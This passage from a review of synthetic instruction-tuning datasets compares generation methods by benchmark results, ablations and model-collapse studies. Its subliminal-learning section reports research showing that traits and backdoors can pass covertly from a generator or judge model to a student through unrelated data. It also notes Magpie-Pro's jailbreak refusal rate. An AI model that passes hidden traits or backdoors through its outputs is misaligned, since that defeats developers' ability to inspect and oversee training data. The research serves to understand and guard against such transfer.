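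Magpie's success in conversation did not extend to arithmetic. The model trained on Magpie-Pro solved 47.9% of the GSM8K problems, fewer than models trained on WildChat or UltraChat and 19 points below the one trained on OpenHermes 2.5. Adding reasoning tasks that Xu and colleagues had also generated without documents raised the score to 63.1%, so the original weakness came mainly from the mix of tasks. The Magpie-Pro model also refused fewer jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than Meta's official model, 80% compared with 93%.

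### Document-based datasets in their own papers

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested Humpback on the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged each model against text-davinci-003. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback won 83.7% of the time. Guanaco, the same base model tuned on 9,000 human-written examples from Open Assistant, won 71.8%, and LIMA, tuned on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%. Human judges gave broadly similar results. But Humpback's training data also included its human-written seed pairs and was several times larger than Guanaco's or LIMA's.

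Models distilled without documents did even better, despite being much smaller. Vicuna, a 33-billion-parameter model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, had a win rate of 89.0%, and a 13-billion-parameter WizardLM reached 86.3%. Humpback wasn't trained on a stronger model's outputs, so these results show how much a strong generator can contribute rather than any disadvantage of using documents.

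Li and colleagues also estimated how efficiently each dataset uses additional examples. They tuned LLaMA-7B on samples of different sizes and fitted

*w* = α log *N* + *C*,

where *w* is the win rate, *N* is the number of examples and α measures how quickly the win rate rises as the data grows. Humpback had the highest α, at 6.95, followed by WizardLM's data (5.69). Open Assistant scored 4.43, LIMA 2.86 and Alpaca 1.99. A steep slope does not mean a high win rate at any given size, because *C* differs too. The answers also matter here, since a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4 had an α of 5.40.

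These win rates are not comparable with Magpie's. Zhu and colleagues list a raw win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval 2 for the 70-billion-parameter Humpback. On the earlier version of the benchmark, the same size of Humpback had a win rate of 87.9%. Most of the drop comes from AlpacaEval 2's stronger reference model, GPT-4 Turbo.

Zhu and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B on their million SynthQuestions examples and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 18.9%. They list 18.5% for MAmmoTH2, which also draws on web pages. The two models score almost the same on GSM8K, at 70.5% and 70.4%. MAmmoTH2 scores much higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (35.8% against 22.7%), but it was trained on ten times as many pairs and had further training on separate mathematics and code datasets.

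A fairer test tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 examples from each dataset. The model scored 17.3% on AlpacaEval 2 when tuned on SynthQuestions, 16.1% with OpenHermes 2.5, and about 11% with either MAmmoTH2 or GenQA. SynthQuestions and MAmmoTH2 are both document-based, but MAmmoTH2 did no better than GenQA, a fully synthetic dataset with some of the lowest scores in Xu and colleagues' study.

In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues used the same model to answer requests from every dataset. They took 100,000 requests from each dataset, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write five answers to each request, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They then trained copies of the SynthQuestions student to prefer the best answer to the worst. The copy trained on SynthQuestions requests had a raw win rate of 33.8%, and the copies trained on requests from the other three datasets had between 28.5%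 and 28.9%. This is reasonable evidence that the SynthQuestions requests themselves were more useful, although the raw win rate doesn't correct for answer length.

Magpie is missing from all of these comparisons, including the appendix with the full results. Zhu and colleagues' main table also understates the win rate of OpenHermes 2.5. It lists 9.9%, which is the figure Xu and colleagues report for the first version of OpenHermes. They report 12.9% for version 2.5.

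Judging by the scores in their respective papers, Magpie-Air seems better for conversation (22.0% against 18.9%) and SynthQuestions for GSM8K (70.5% against 52.2%). Neither difference is reliable, because training and testing procedures vary so much between papers. For example, Xu and colleagues report 48.8% on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B tuned on WildChat, but Jiang and colleagues report 60.3% for the same base model and dataset. SynthQuestions also includes requests generated from pages of mathematics, which would help on GSM8K even if documents were not useful in general.

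### Magpie against four document-based methods

Jiang and colleagues came closest to a direct test while evaluating Web Reconstruction in 2025. They tuned Llama-3-8B separately on 100,000 pairs from Magpie and from each of four document-based methods. Every method used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the generator, and the document-based methods all used the same collection of web pages. Each score in the table is an average over five training runs. IFEval contains 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Its score is the share of prompts whose answers meet every constraint.

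| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 56.2 |
| WebInstruct method | 3.4 | 1.7 | 19.0 | – |
| Backtranslation | 5.2 | 2.8 | 26.9 | – |
| DoG-Instruct method | 11.8 | 8.1 | 36.6 | – |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 14.0 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| Web Reconstruction | 25.3 | 16.5 | 41.4 | 55.6 |
| *With answers from GPT-4o-mini:* | | | | |
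| Requests from existing datasets | 30.4 | 28.0 | 43.3 | 61.9 |
| Magpie | 32.6 | 28.0 | 36.8 | – |
| Web Reconstruction | 34.4 | 31.1 | 43.8 | 60.7 |

Whether a method used documents did not determine how well it scored on AlpacaEval 2. The scores of the four document-based methods span 22 points. Magpie, which is fully synthetic, easily beat three of them and lost to the fourth, Web Reconstruction, by 1.7 points. Having GPT-4o-mini write Magpie's answers raised its score by nine points, about five times that gap.

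Datasets seem to rank higher when the model writes more of the answer in its own words, which it does least in backtranslation and DoG-Instruct. Comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers probably favours training data written in a chatbot's style. The judge has no source to check facts against, so factual accuracy, the main advantage that advocates claim for documents, hardly affects the results.

Jiang and colleagues report a 16.65% improvement for Web Reconstruction over Magpie. This is a relative increase in the average of five scores. Two of those scores come from IFEval, where Web Reconstruction has its biggest lead. Web Reconstruction's requests contain constraints close to what IFEval measures. A generator could also write such constraints without documents, so this part of the lead may have little to do with the web pages.

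Web Reconstruction did have an advantage on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Tuning on Magpie lowered the base model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 60.6% to 58.6%, and its score on MATH from 19.6% to 16.1%. Tuning on Web Reconstruction raised them slightly, to 60.9% and 20.3%. Magpie was slightly ahead on GSM8K and a programming test. Since the pages included mathematics and code, the type of task could again explain some of the difference.

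The low scores at the top of the table may be unfair to the original methods. Jiang and colleagues reimplemented three of them, and most of the pages they used came from the general web, which doesn't suit WebInstruct. MAmmoTH2's much higher score on the same benchmark suggests that better pages would have helped. The comparison between Magpie and Web Reconstruction is more trustworthy. Web Reconstruction, the document-based method, scored two or three points higher on open-ended requests.

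The choice of generator may matter even more when the tasks are hard. When Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3-70B-Instruct in PiKa, using the same expert-level prompts, the average rating of the answers fell to 7.0. Magpie-Pro, which the same Llama model generated, was rated 9.0, but its questions were far easier. Two methods that perform equally well with the same generator on everyday questions may therefore differ on specialised ones.

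### Human requests with newer answers

Researchers may call a dataset human-written when people wrote only the requests. ShareGPT and WildChat pair people's messages with replies from OpenAI's models, and models trained on these datasets got modest scores in 2024 partly because the replies were old. Pairing human requests with newer replies is a better test of whether the requests are still worth collecting.

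*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares Magpie's datasets with human requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M that recent open-weight models answered. Llama-3.1-8B did better when trained on these request-answer pairs than on Magpie's datasets. Overall, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did slightly worse with the new pairs than with a multi-turn version of Magpie, but it did better on the first turn. The paper attributes the advantage of the new pairs to the human-written instructions. The OLMo result suggests that this advantage is small enough to depend on the base model and on whether the training data contains follow-up questions.

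Results for Jiang and colleagues' mixture of existing datasets support a similar conclusion. The mixture contains 100,000 requests from collections that involved varying amounts of human effort, and GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to all of them. The mixture was slightly behind Magpie on AlpacaEval 2, level with it on Arena-Hard and 6.5 points ahead on IFEval. Web Reconstruction beat the mixture on all three, though only narrowly on IFEval. With Qwen2.5 as the student, the mixture and Web Reconstruction were almost equal on AlpacaEval 2 at 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, but Web Reconstruction led by 4.1 points at 14 billion.

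Careful selection makes human requests more effective as training data. Llama-3-8B scored 16.8 on AlpacaEval 2 when tuned on the 29,000 demanding human requests that Zhu and colleagues used as examples for SynthQuestions, compared with 14.6 when tuned on the 652,000 conversations in WildChat. Zhu and colleagues had replaced the original replies with newer answers, which may account for part of this lead. The same base model scored 15.6 when tuned on 100,000 SynthQuestions examples, so the human requests did slightly better with less than a third of the data. SynthQuestions scored higher only with more examples, reaching 18.9 at a million.

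This points to the limited supply of good human requests as a practical reason for generating more. Few of the human requests that Zhu and colleagues screened met all their criteria, while a generator can keep writing demanding requests as long as there are new pages.

### Answer length and the judge's taste

A dataset with long answers teaches the student to write long answers, which tends to raise its raw win rate. In Zhu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-14B had a raw win rate of 22.2% after training on SynthQuestions and 13.2% after training on OpenHermes 2.5. After correction for length, the win rates were 24.3% with SynthQuestions and 24.9% with OpenHermes. SynthQuestions averages 802 tokens per turn, more than twice as many as OpenHermes, and length seems to account for its entire nine-point lead.

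In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether long answers also make better training data. They tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one tuned on all 52,000 examples. It also beat a model tuned on LIMA's hand-picked data, winning 46.3% of comparisons and losing 28.3%, with the rest ties. Alpaca is the fully synthetic dataset in which earlier inspections had found so many faults, so choosing the right examples mattered more than whether people had written them.

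Because GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, Zhao and colleagues ran several checks:

- They prevented the rival Alpaca models from ending an answer before 150 tokens. The judge still preferred the model tuned on the longest examples.
- They used prompts to make two Mistral models write answers of similar length, averaging 197 and 184 tokens. The model tuned on the longest examples won again.
- They collected 425 human preferences between this model and the one tuned on all of Alpaca, asking people to ignore length. It won 71% of the time.

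The first check is weak because forcing a model to continue after it has finished may only add padding. The other two are more convincing. Length alone also does not explain the result, since the student trained on LIMA lost even though LIMA's training answers are about twice as long as those in the selected Alpaca set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more information and are harder to memorise, which pushes the student to learn how to construct an answer.

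The advantage was small in absolute terms. On AlpacaEval 2, without length correction, the model tuned on the longest examples won 3.2% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the models tuned on the full Alpaca set and on LIMA. Having GPT-3.5-Turbo critique and rewrite the 1,000 answers raised this to 6.0%, even though the new model's answers were slightly shorter on average. In this study, too, improving the answers raised the win rate more than choosing better instructions did.

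Style can also hide mistakes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's replies to a wide range of human requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and sometimes did worse. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, one model copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

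More imitation data did not fix this, but a larger base model helped on every test. Narrow training data worked much better. Starting from ten examples, ChatGPT generated 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one benchmark, and training on them greatly improved the model's accuracy on that benchmark. Fully synthetic data like this can therefore improve factual answers when it covers the right kind of question.

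Gudibande and colleagues did not test document-based data, but their findings apply to most of the comparisons here. Magpie trains a student to imitate Llama-3-Instruct, and imitation of style would produce the pattern of high win rates with flat or falling knowledge scores. Web Reconstruction also imitates its generator, though with a page in the prompt. Humpback's answers come from people, and its 65-billion-parameter student scored 59.0% on MMLU, up from the base model's 54.8%. But it lost four points on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and multiple-choice scores can rise because a tuned model handles the format better. None of these studies measured how often the students' open-ended answers were true, which would be the most direct test of the argument for documents.

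### Combining datasets

Combining sources often works better than using one. GPT-3 got its best ROUGE-L score when trained on Self-Instruct and Super-Natural Instructions together. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Web Reconstruction pairs and 50,000 pairs from their mixture of existing datasets. It beat models trained on 100,000 pairs from either source alone on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and IFEval. Since the total was the same, the improvement did not come from having more data. Training on all 200,000 pairs helped only slightly more.

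*Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports a similar result for a collection that combines selected and newly synthesised instructions. Among earlier public datasets, Magpie-Pro improved Llama-3.1-8B the most in conversation, and the resulting model outperformed Meta's official version. The model trained on Infinity-Instruct did better than the Magpie-Pro model on all three conversation tests, and it also surpassed the official model on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper credits the diversity and quality of the instructions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

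Developers' choices are weaker evidence, because they reflect cost, licensing and convenience as well as performance. For their MagpieLM chat models, Xu and colleagues selected 550,000 instructions from several Magpie datasets and had a different model, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, write new answers. The developers of the Romanian Neurograf models also chose to generate answers without source passages. Both teams found a model's knowledge good enough to use for the answers, but their choices do not show that they tested this approach against a document-based alternative.

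## Experiments that change one part of the pipeline

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a method and keeps everything else the same, so any change in the result should come from that component. Comparing whole datasets can't isolate causes. For example, Web Reconstruction's lead over Magpie could have come from its web pages, its constraints or its mix of tasks.

Ablations also have a weakness, because removing one component often changes several things at once. Removing the source document, for example, deprives the generator of facts, a subject and usually part of its prompt. An ablation is therefore informative only to the extent that its two arms are otherwise alike.

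### Taking the documents away from SynthQuestions

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether documents help. They generated 100,000 requests without documents by showing Llama-3-70B-Instruct some human requests and asking for new ones, then compared these with 100,000 requests from SynthQuestions. One version without documents drew its examples at random from the 29,000 demanding human requests. The other drew one of these and added the most similar requests from the much larger unfiltered collection. They then tuned Llama-3-8B on each set.

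| Training requests | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SynthQuestions, full method | 15.6 | 58.3 |
| SynthQuestions, without pages of mathematics and code | 15.5 | 50.3 |
| No pages, similar human requests as examples | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| No pages, random human requests as examples | 10.6 | 43.8 |

Removing the pages lowered the model's score by about five points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 13 to 14.5 points on GSM8K. How the examples were chosen made little difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that grounding is critical.

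The second row weakens that conclusion for arithmetic. SynthQuestions draws most of its pages from the general web but adds some about mathematics and code, and leaving out only those additions lowered the GSM8K score by eight points. More than half of the drop could come from having fewer mathematical requests, and a designer could also get such requests by asking a generator for them, as Magpie did. Working without pages scored five to seven points lower on GSM8K than using general web pages alone. The AlpacaEval 2 result still holds, because removing the mathematics and code pages barely changed it.

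The version without pages also lacked the invented user and the user's motive. Including them might have recovered some of the five points, since adding personas made PiKa's instructions much harder even though PiKa used no source pages.

The prompts may have differed too. When given a page, the generator had to reason about its design before writing, and then produce a request that would challenge "the most capable AI" and meet seven listed criteria. Zhu and colleagues do not print the prompt for the version without pages. If it only asked for more requests like the examples, part of the gap comes from asking for something difficult.

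The researchers also don't say whether both versions went through the same filter. The pipeline keeps only the best-scoring requests in each topic, which raises the average score and spreads the data across topics. It also sets a minimum score, but this hardly matters because it removed almost nothing from SynthQuestions. For the other version, the researchers report only that they collected 100,000 requests.

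Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote requests from pages, while a model almost nine times larger wrote requests without them. The smaller model still produced better training data, so a weak generator can't explain why the data written without pages did worse.

On GSM8K, both versions without pages also scored well below the 56.2% that Jiang and colleagues measured for the same base model before tuning. Testing procedures differ between papers, but the gap could mean that the pages mainly kept tuning from damaging arithmetic the model could already do.

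The ablation is good evidence that a page, a user, a motive and a demanding prompt together produce better requests than imitating human examples. Measuring the page's own contribution would require another arm, in which the same 8-billion-parameter model follows the same prompt and invents a user and a motive, but starts from a short topic instead of a page.

### Replacing only the answers

Wang and colleagues kept Self-Instruct's instructions and inputs but had a newer model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, rewrite the answers. The model trained on the rewritten answers did 10% better in human ratings than the one trained on the original answers.

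The improvement is large compared with the gain from more data, since adding instructions beyond the first 16,000 had barely helped. In the audit of the dataset, GPT-3's outputs were much worse than its instructions, which suggests that the new model helped by improving the weakest part of the data. It could do little for the examples in which the input didn't suit the instruction, about a fifth of the dataset.

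This swap probably made the answers fuller and better organised as well as more accurate, because the original outputs were very short and text-davinci-003 had been trained on human feedback to write what people like to read. The experiment shows that which model writes the answers matters a great deal, but it can't show which quality of the answers was responsible.

Wang and colleagues suggest that human annotators could do the same job, or that a reward model could pick the better outputs. Documents are another possible remedy. A researcher could test this by keeping the requests fixed and having one model answer each twice, once with the source page in its prompt and once without. Comparing two student models, each trained on one set of answers, would then show what the page contributes to accuracy. The SynthQuestions ablation doesn't test this because it varied the source of the requests.

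### Turning the same pages into different training data

The FineInstructions experiments use the same web documents throughout and vary how they are turned into training data. Patel and colleagues trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch, which avoids relying on base models that have already seen unknown amounts of instruction data. Each model received about 300 billion tokens derived from the documents. To keep the amounts equal, the researchers randomly discarded question-answer pairs until the combined length of a document's pairs did not exceed the length of the document, which left about three pairs per document.

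FineInstructions tested the models on MixEval, a selection of questions from existing benchmarks whose results track human preferences. GPT-5 mini compared each response with a reference answer. The paper also used AlpacaEval to compare the FineInstructions model directly with each of the other models.

| What the documents became | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | Win rate of FineInstructions against this model |
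|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text, unchanged | 24.0 | 17.1 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased text (WRAP) | 22.8 | 18.4 | 65.1% |
| A mixture of summaries, lists, questions and rewrites (Nemotron-CC) | 24.5 | 16.7 | 65.9% |
| Question-answer pairs only | 27.1 | 18.9 | 76.1% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | – |

Plain question-answer pairs came second on MixEval but did worst in the direct comparison. Training on exam-style questions seems to have helped the model with exams without teaching it to write replies that the judge chose. FineInstructions did better on both, which Patel and colleagues attribute to the diversity of its questions, which come from real users' queries.

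That explanation is plausible, but the two question-answer datasets differ in other ways. FineInstructions copies most of each answer from the page, its questions make sense on their own, and a judge model filters the pairs. Only the judge has its own ablation. On the 300-billion-token collection, filtering left the MixEval score about the same (33.0 with the judge, 33.3 without), but the model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of direct comparisons with the one trained on unfiltered data. On a 23-billion-token collection, it won only 46.5%. The filter therefore can't explain the lead on MixEval, and its effect on open-ended replies is inconsistent.

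Patel and colleagues also propose that question-answer pairs help a model absorb knowledge from documents, but results on the separate parts of MixEval give this mixed support. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts without a supplied text, FineInstructions scored 20.9%, against 20.4% for ordinary pretraining and 23.0% for plain question-answer pairs. The large gains were on DROP, where the model reads a passage and reasons about its quantities (from 13.6% to 38.0%), and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions (from 28.0% to 45.2%). Recall did improve with the smaller collection, which the models went through four times, and the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2% to 13.2%.

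A FineInstructions model with only 300 million parameters scored 31.9 on MixEval, almost as high as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters (33.0). The small model can't have stored as many facts as one 23 times its size, so much of its advantage must come from how it handles questions. A model trained only on web pages has had little practice at answering questions, and the comparison partly measures that lack of practice.

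The results show that the same documents can yield much better or worse training data depending on how a pipeline uses them, and varied, realistic questions probably account for a large part of the difference. Because every arm of the experiment used documents, the results can't show whether data generated from documents is better than data a model generates without them.

### Varying the prompt, the generator and the source text

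Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, varied the parts of such a pipeline more systematically. They used a model to rephrase web pages. In the standard set-up, a student with 1.2 billion parameters trains from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original web text. Its score is an average over 12 benchmarks. Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, which roughly indicates how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

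Changing the prompt while keeping the same pages and generator (Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters) produced scores from 11.8, for a prompt that extracts knowledge into textbook-style passages, to 15.3, for one that turns the page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Prompts for a table with a question about it (14.8), question-answer pairs (14.6) and a list of frequently asked questions (14.5) also beat DCLM, the best of the unmodified web collections, which scored 13.8. Most prompts that only restated the page did not beat DCLM.

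By contrast, increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters generally did not help. The score rose from 13.8 with 270 million parameters to 15.3 with 1 billion, but was only 14.8 with 27 billion. The result was similar with a student of 6.2 billion parameters, so the original student's small size was not what limited the gains. One exception was a complicated prompt that asks the generator to plan before rewriting, which worked somewhat better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

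This contrasts with Self-Instruct, where using a better model to write the answers improved the student considerably. A generator that rephrases a page can take the facts from it instead of relying on what it learned in training. The two experiments concern different stages of training and use different tests, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the SynthQuestions ablation, in which a small model given pages outperformed a large one without them.

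The generator's model family did matter. Averaged over four prompts, data from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, gave a score of 16.6, while data from similarly sized models in five other families gave between 14.5 and 15.5. SmolLM2 followed the prompt less reliably than Alibaba's Qwen 3. In a sample of 1,000 word problems, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, while every Qwen 3 output contained both a problem and a solution. But 115 of the Qwen 3 outputs began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

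Niklaus and colleagues call this uniformity "template collapse" and conclude that variety matters more than following the format. But the two models differ in many respects, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety. For instance, SmolLM2's instruction tuning included rewriting tasks, which may have made it better at this job. Across the models, rigid formatting correlated only weakly with lower scores (−0.29). A stronger test would use one generator and force some of its outputs to start the same way.

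Even low-quality pages helped once they were rephrased, as long as the other half of the training text was good. A student trained only on original high-quality pages scored 11.8. Replacing half of them with rephrased low-quality pages raised the score to 13.0, and using rephrased high-quality pages instead raised it to 14.3. When both halves came from low-quality pages, one rephrased and one original, the score fell to 9.6.

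Students trained on rephrased text alone did worse for every prompt tested than students whose data also included original text, though the difference for word problems was negligible (15.2 against 15.3). The largest drop was for tutorials, from 14.3 to 12.3. Most of the gain from adding original text was on tests of everyday language and common sense. The rephrased formats helped mainly with knowledge and reading comprehension, and Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of that gain may occur because their formats resemble the benchmarks.

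FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens generated by SmolLM2, is based on these findings. Like FineInstructions, it has no counterpart generated without documents.

### Scoring examples by their effect on the student

Ablations take a lot of compute because each one needs a new training run, and they measure the combined effect of thousands of examples. An influence score estimates how a single example would affect a particular student model. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a score to guide the generation of question-answer pairs.

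The method depends on gradients. For any example, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would change the loss most. If training on a synthetic pair *z* would push the parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on a trusted test question *z′*, then *z* is useful for that question. The score adds this up over the course of training:

influence(*z*, *z′*) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(*z′*; θᵢ), Γ(*z*, θᵢ)).

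Here θᵢ is the model's parameters after the *i*th pass through the data, ηᵢ is the average size of the training steps in that pass, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and Γ is the gradient of *z* after the training algorithm adjusts it. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when learning from *z* would make the answer to *z′* worse.

Fan and colleagues checked the score by drawing random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic pairs and training a model on each. A subset's average influence explained a little over half of the variation in accuracy between the resulting models. Closeness to real examples in embedding space poorly predicted whether a synthetic pair would help, since a pair could resemble the test questions in content and still move the model in an unhelpful direction. This is a problem for the maps and diversity scores used to inspect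 datasets, because most are computed from embeddings.

Fan and colleagues then used influence as a reward. One model reads a source document and writes a rubric, a list of qualities that a good question about the document should have. A second model writes a question-answer pair to fit the rubric. If the pair passes basic format and safety checks, its influence score becomes the reward for the first model. That model gradually learns to write rubrics that lead to more useful pairs.

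Qwen3-8B tuned on the resulting data scored 57.0% on the history section of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The same base model scored 52.8% with WildChat, 51.7% with SynthQuestions and 50.4% with a version of Web Reconstruction. But the reward used questions from a separate part of that same history section, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model scored lower with the new data (78.1%) than with SynthQuestions (80.2%). In the medical experiment, the reward used the official test questions of MedQA, an examination benchmark, so the reported MedQA score is not a fair test.

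Usefulness in this sense depends on the student and on the questions used to measure success. All the pairs were generated from documents, so the study doesn't test generation without them. The score could help with that comparison, because a researcher could compute it for pairs written with and without the same page before doing any full training runs.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

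All these experiments rest on the assumption that a student learns only what is visible in its examples. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. A generator with a system prompt that makes it obsessed with cats continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A program deletes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining lists and never receives the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

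Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the generator and student shared a base model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect depends on a small number of "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where generators with different traits would have chosen different tokens. A number can be a divergence token even if it has nothing to do with cats. Excluding these tokens from training removes most of the effect.

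Later studies report that a wider range of traits and behaviour can transfer from the generator to the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up traits related to the generator's own, such as a preference for a similar colour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complex behaviour transferred too, including learned abilities and backdoors (hidden responses to a particular trigger).

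Nief and colleagues have questioned how robust the effect is. They point out that the original experiments on open models used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition, called its rank, limits how complex the change can be. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they tuned all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untuned model's 8.9%.

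Researchers also disagree about whether the two models must be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported that transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. That study used base models instead of chat models, and in some experiments the student learned from the generator's full probabilities, which carry more information than the chosen tokens. A shared base model seems to make transfer easier, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

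### What this means for self-training and for documents

In plain self-training, GPT-3 learns only from its own output, which could strengthen its existing tendencies but couldn't give it a preference from another model.

This changes when a designer gives the generator special instructions. In the cat experiment, a model learned from a prompted copy of itself, and Self-Align deliberately uses the same arrangement to teach a model its principles. If a prompt has unintended effects on the generator's behaviour, the student may learn those too. These effects would presumably be more concentrated with a single fixed system prompt than with varied prompts, such as ones that use thousands of personas.

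Llama-3-8B is also closely related to its teacher when it is trained on Magpie's smaller dataset, because the teacher is an aligned version of the same base model. Subliminal transfer should be easiest in such a pair, although the LoRA findings suggest that tuning all the weights would reduce the risk. The traits in the experiments were also unusually strong because researchers had induced them deliberately.

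How much a document protects against hidden signals depends on who wrote the answer, because the student is normally trained to predict only the answer. In backtranslation a person wrote it, so the student gets almost no direct training on the generator's choices. FineInstructions offers nearly as much protection because it copies most of each answer from the document. In Web Reconstruction and SynthQuestions, a model writes the answers in its own words, which leaves as much room for hidden signals as in Magpie. The document may make those answers more accurate, but accuracy doesn't keep hidden signals out, since the lists of numbers contained nothing false either. These are inferences from experiments on narrow, artificial data, and document-based instruction data would need to be tested separately.

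It is harder to rule out that filters pass on a model's hidden preferences. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs and the judge model contributed only scores, yet the judge's hidden preference could still reach the student. A filter that keeps or discards pairs gives much less feedback than repeated scoring, so the risk is probably smaller. Grounding the data in documents doesn't remove it, because document-based methods also rely on judge models. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models, so using an unrelated judge is a simple precaution.

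## Repeated training on self-generated tasks

Most of the experiments described so far generate a dataset once and train a student on it once. A developer can also repeat the cycle, with each new model writing the tasks for the next. Small distortions can then build up, because each round starts from the quirks of the previous round's data. A lack of documents should matter most here, since without outside input, later models learn about tasks only through earlier ones.

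### How a rare task disappears

Suppose one request in 1,000 is about saving squash seed, and a model generates 1,000 tasks that match this rate on average. Each task has a 99.9% chance of being about something else, so the chance that none of them is about squash is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the next model learns only from this sample and reproduces its proportions, it will never write a squash task, and neither will any later model trained the same way. If a sample contains exactly one squash task, the next sample still has a 37% chance of containing none. With two, the chance is about 14%. Squash tasks can also become more common by chance, but the probability that they have vanished after five rounds is about 73%.

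Fresh documents bring outside information into the loop. If each round also uses 1,000 new web pages, and one page in 1,000 is about saving squash seed, every round has a 63% chance of including at least one such page, regardless of what earlier models have lost. The generator still has to write a suitable task from the page, and it may fail to, as shown by the dull questions that models wrote from Wikipedia passages.

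The calculation treats a model as a perfect copy of its last sample. A real model retains much of its pretraining, so it might write about squash even if no task in the previous round did. But real models also tend to over-produce common tasks, which would make rare ones disappear faster.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The main cause is sampling error, as in the squash example. Errors can also compound over the rounds because a model is too simple to represent the data or because its training procedure introduces a bias.

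Shumailov and colleagues prove two results about closed loops. In the first, if each model copies the proportions in its sample exactly, the loop eventually produces only one type of output, and each type's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Squash tasks would therefore die out with a probability of 99.9%. In the second, each model estimates the mean and variance of a fixed-size sample of numbers, then draws the next sample from a bell curve with those values. The variance shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. Both results describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds, but developers run only a few.

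Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The tuned model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of that text, and they trained the next model on the continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors that it would almost never have produced.

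When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also trained those models for twice as long, so the original text may not be the only reason. The set-up was also harsh because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. Methods such as Magpie sample randomly instead, which preserves more variety.

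The models in this experiment got worse even though the prompts came from human text. Methods that use a document only to prompt the generator, then train the student on the generator's output, may have the same problem.

### Keeping the original data

In a closed loop, each new model trains only on the latest synthetic data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that new text is usually added to the old instead. They trained a series of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose with every round when they replaced the previous data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

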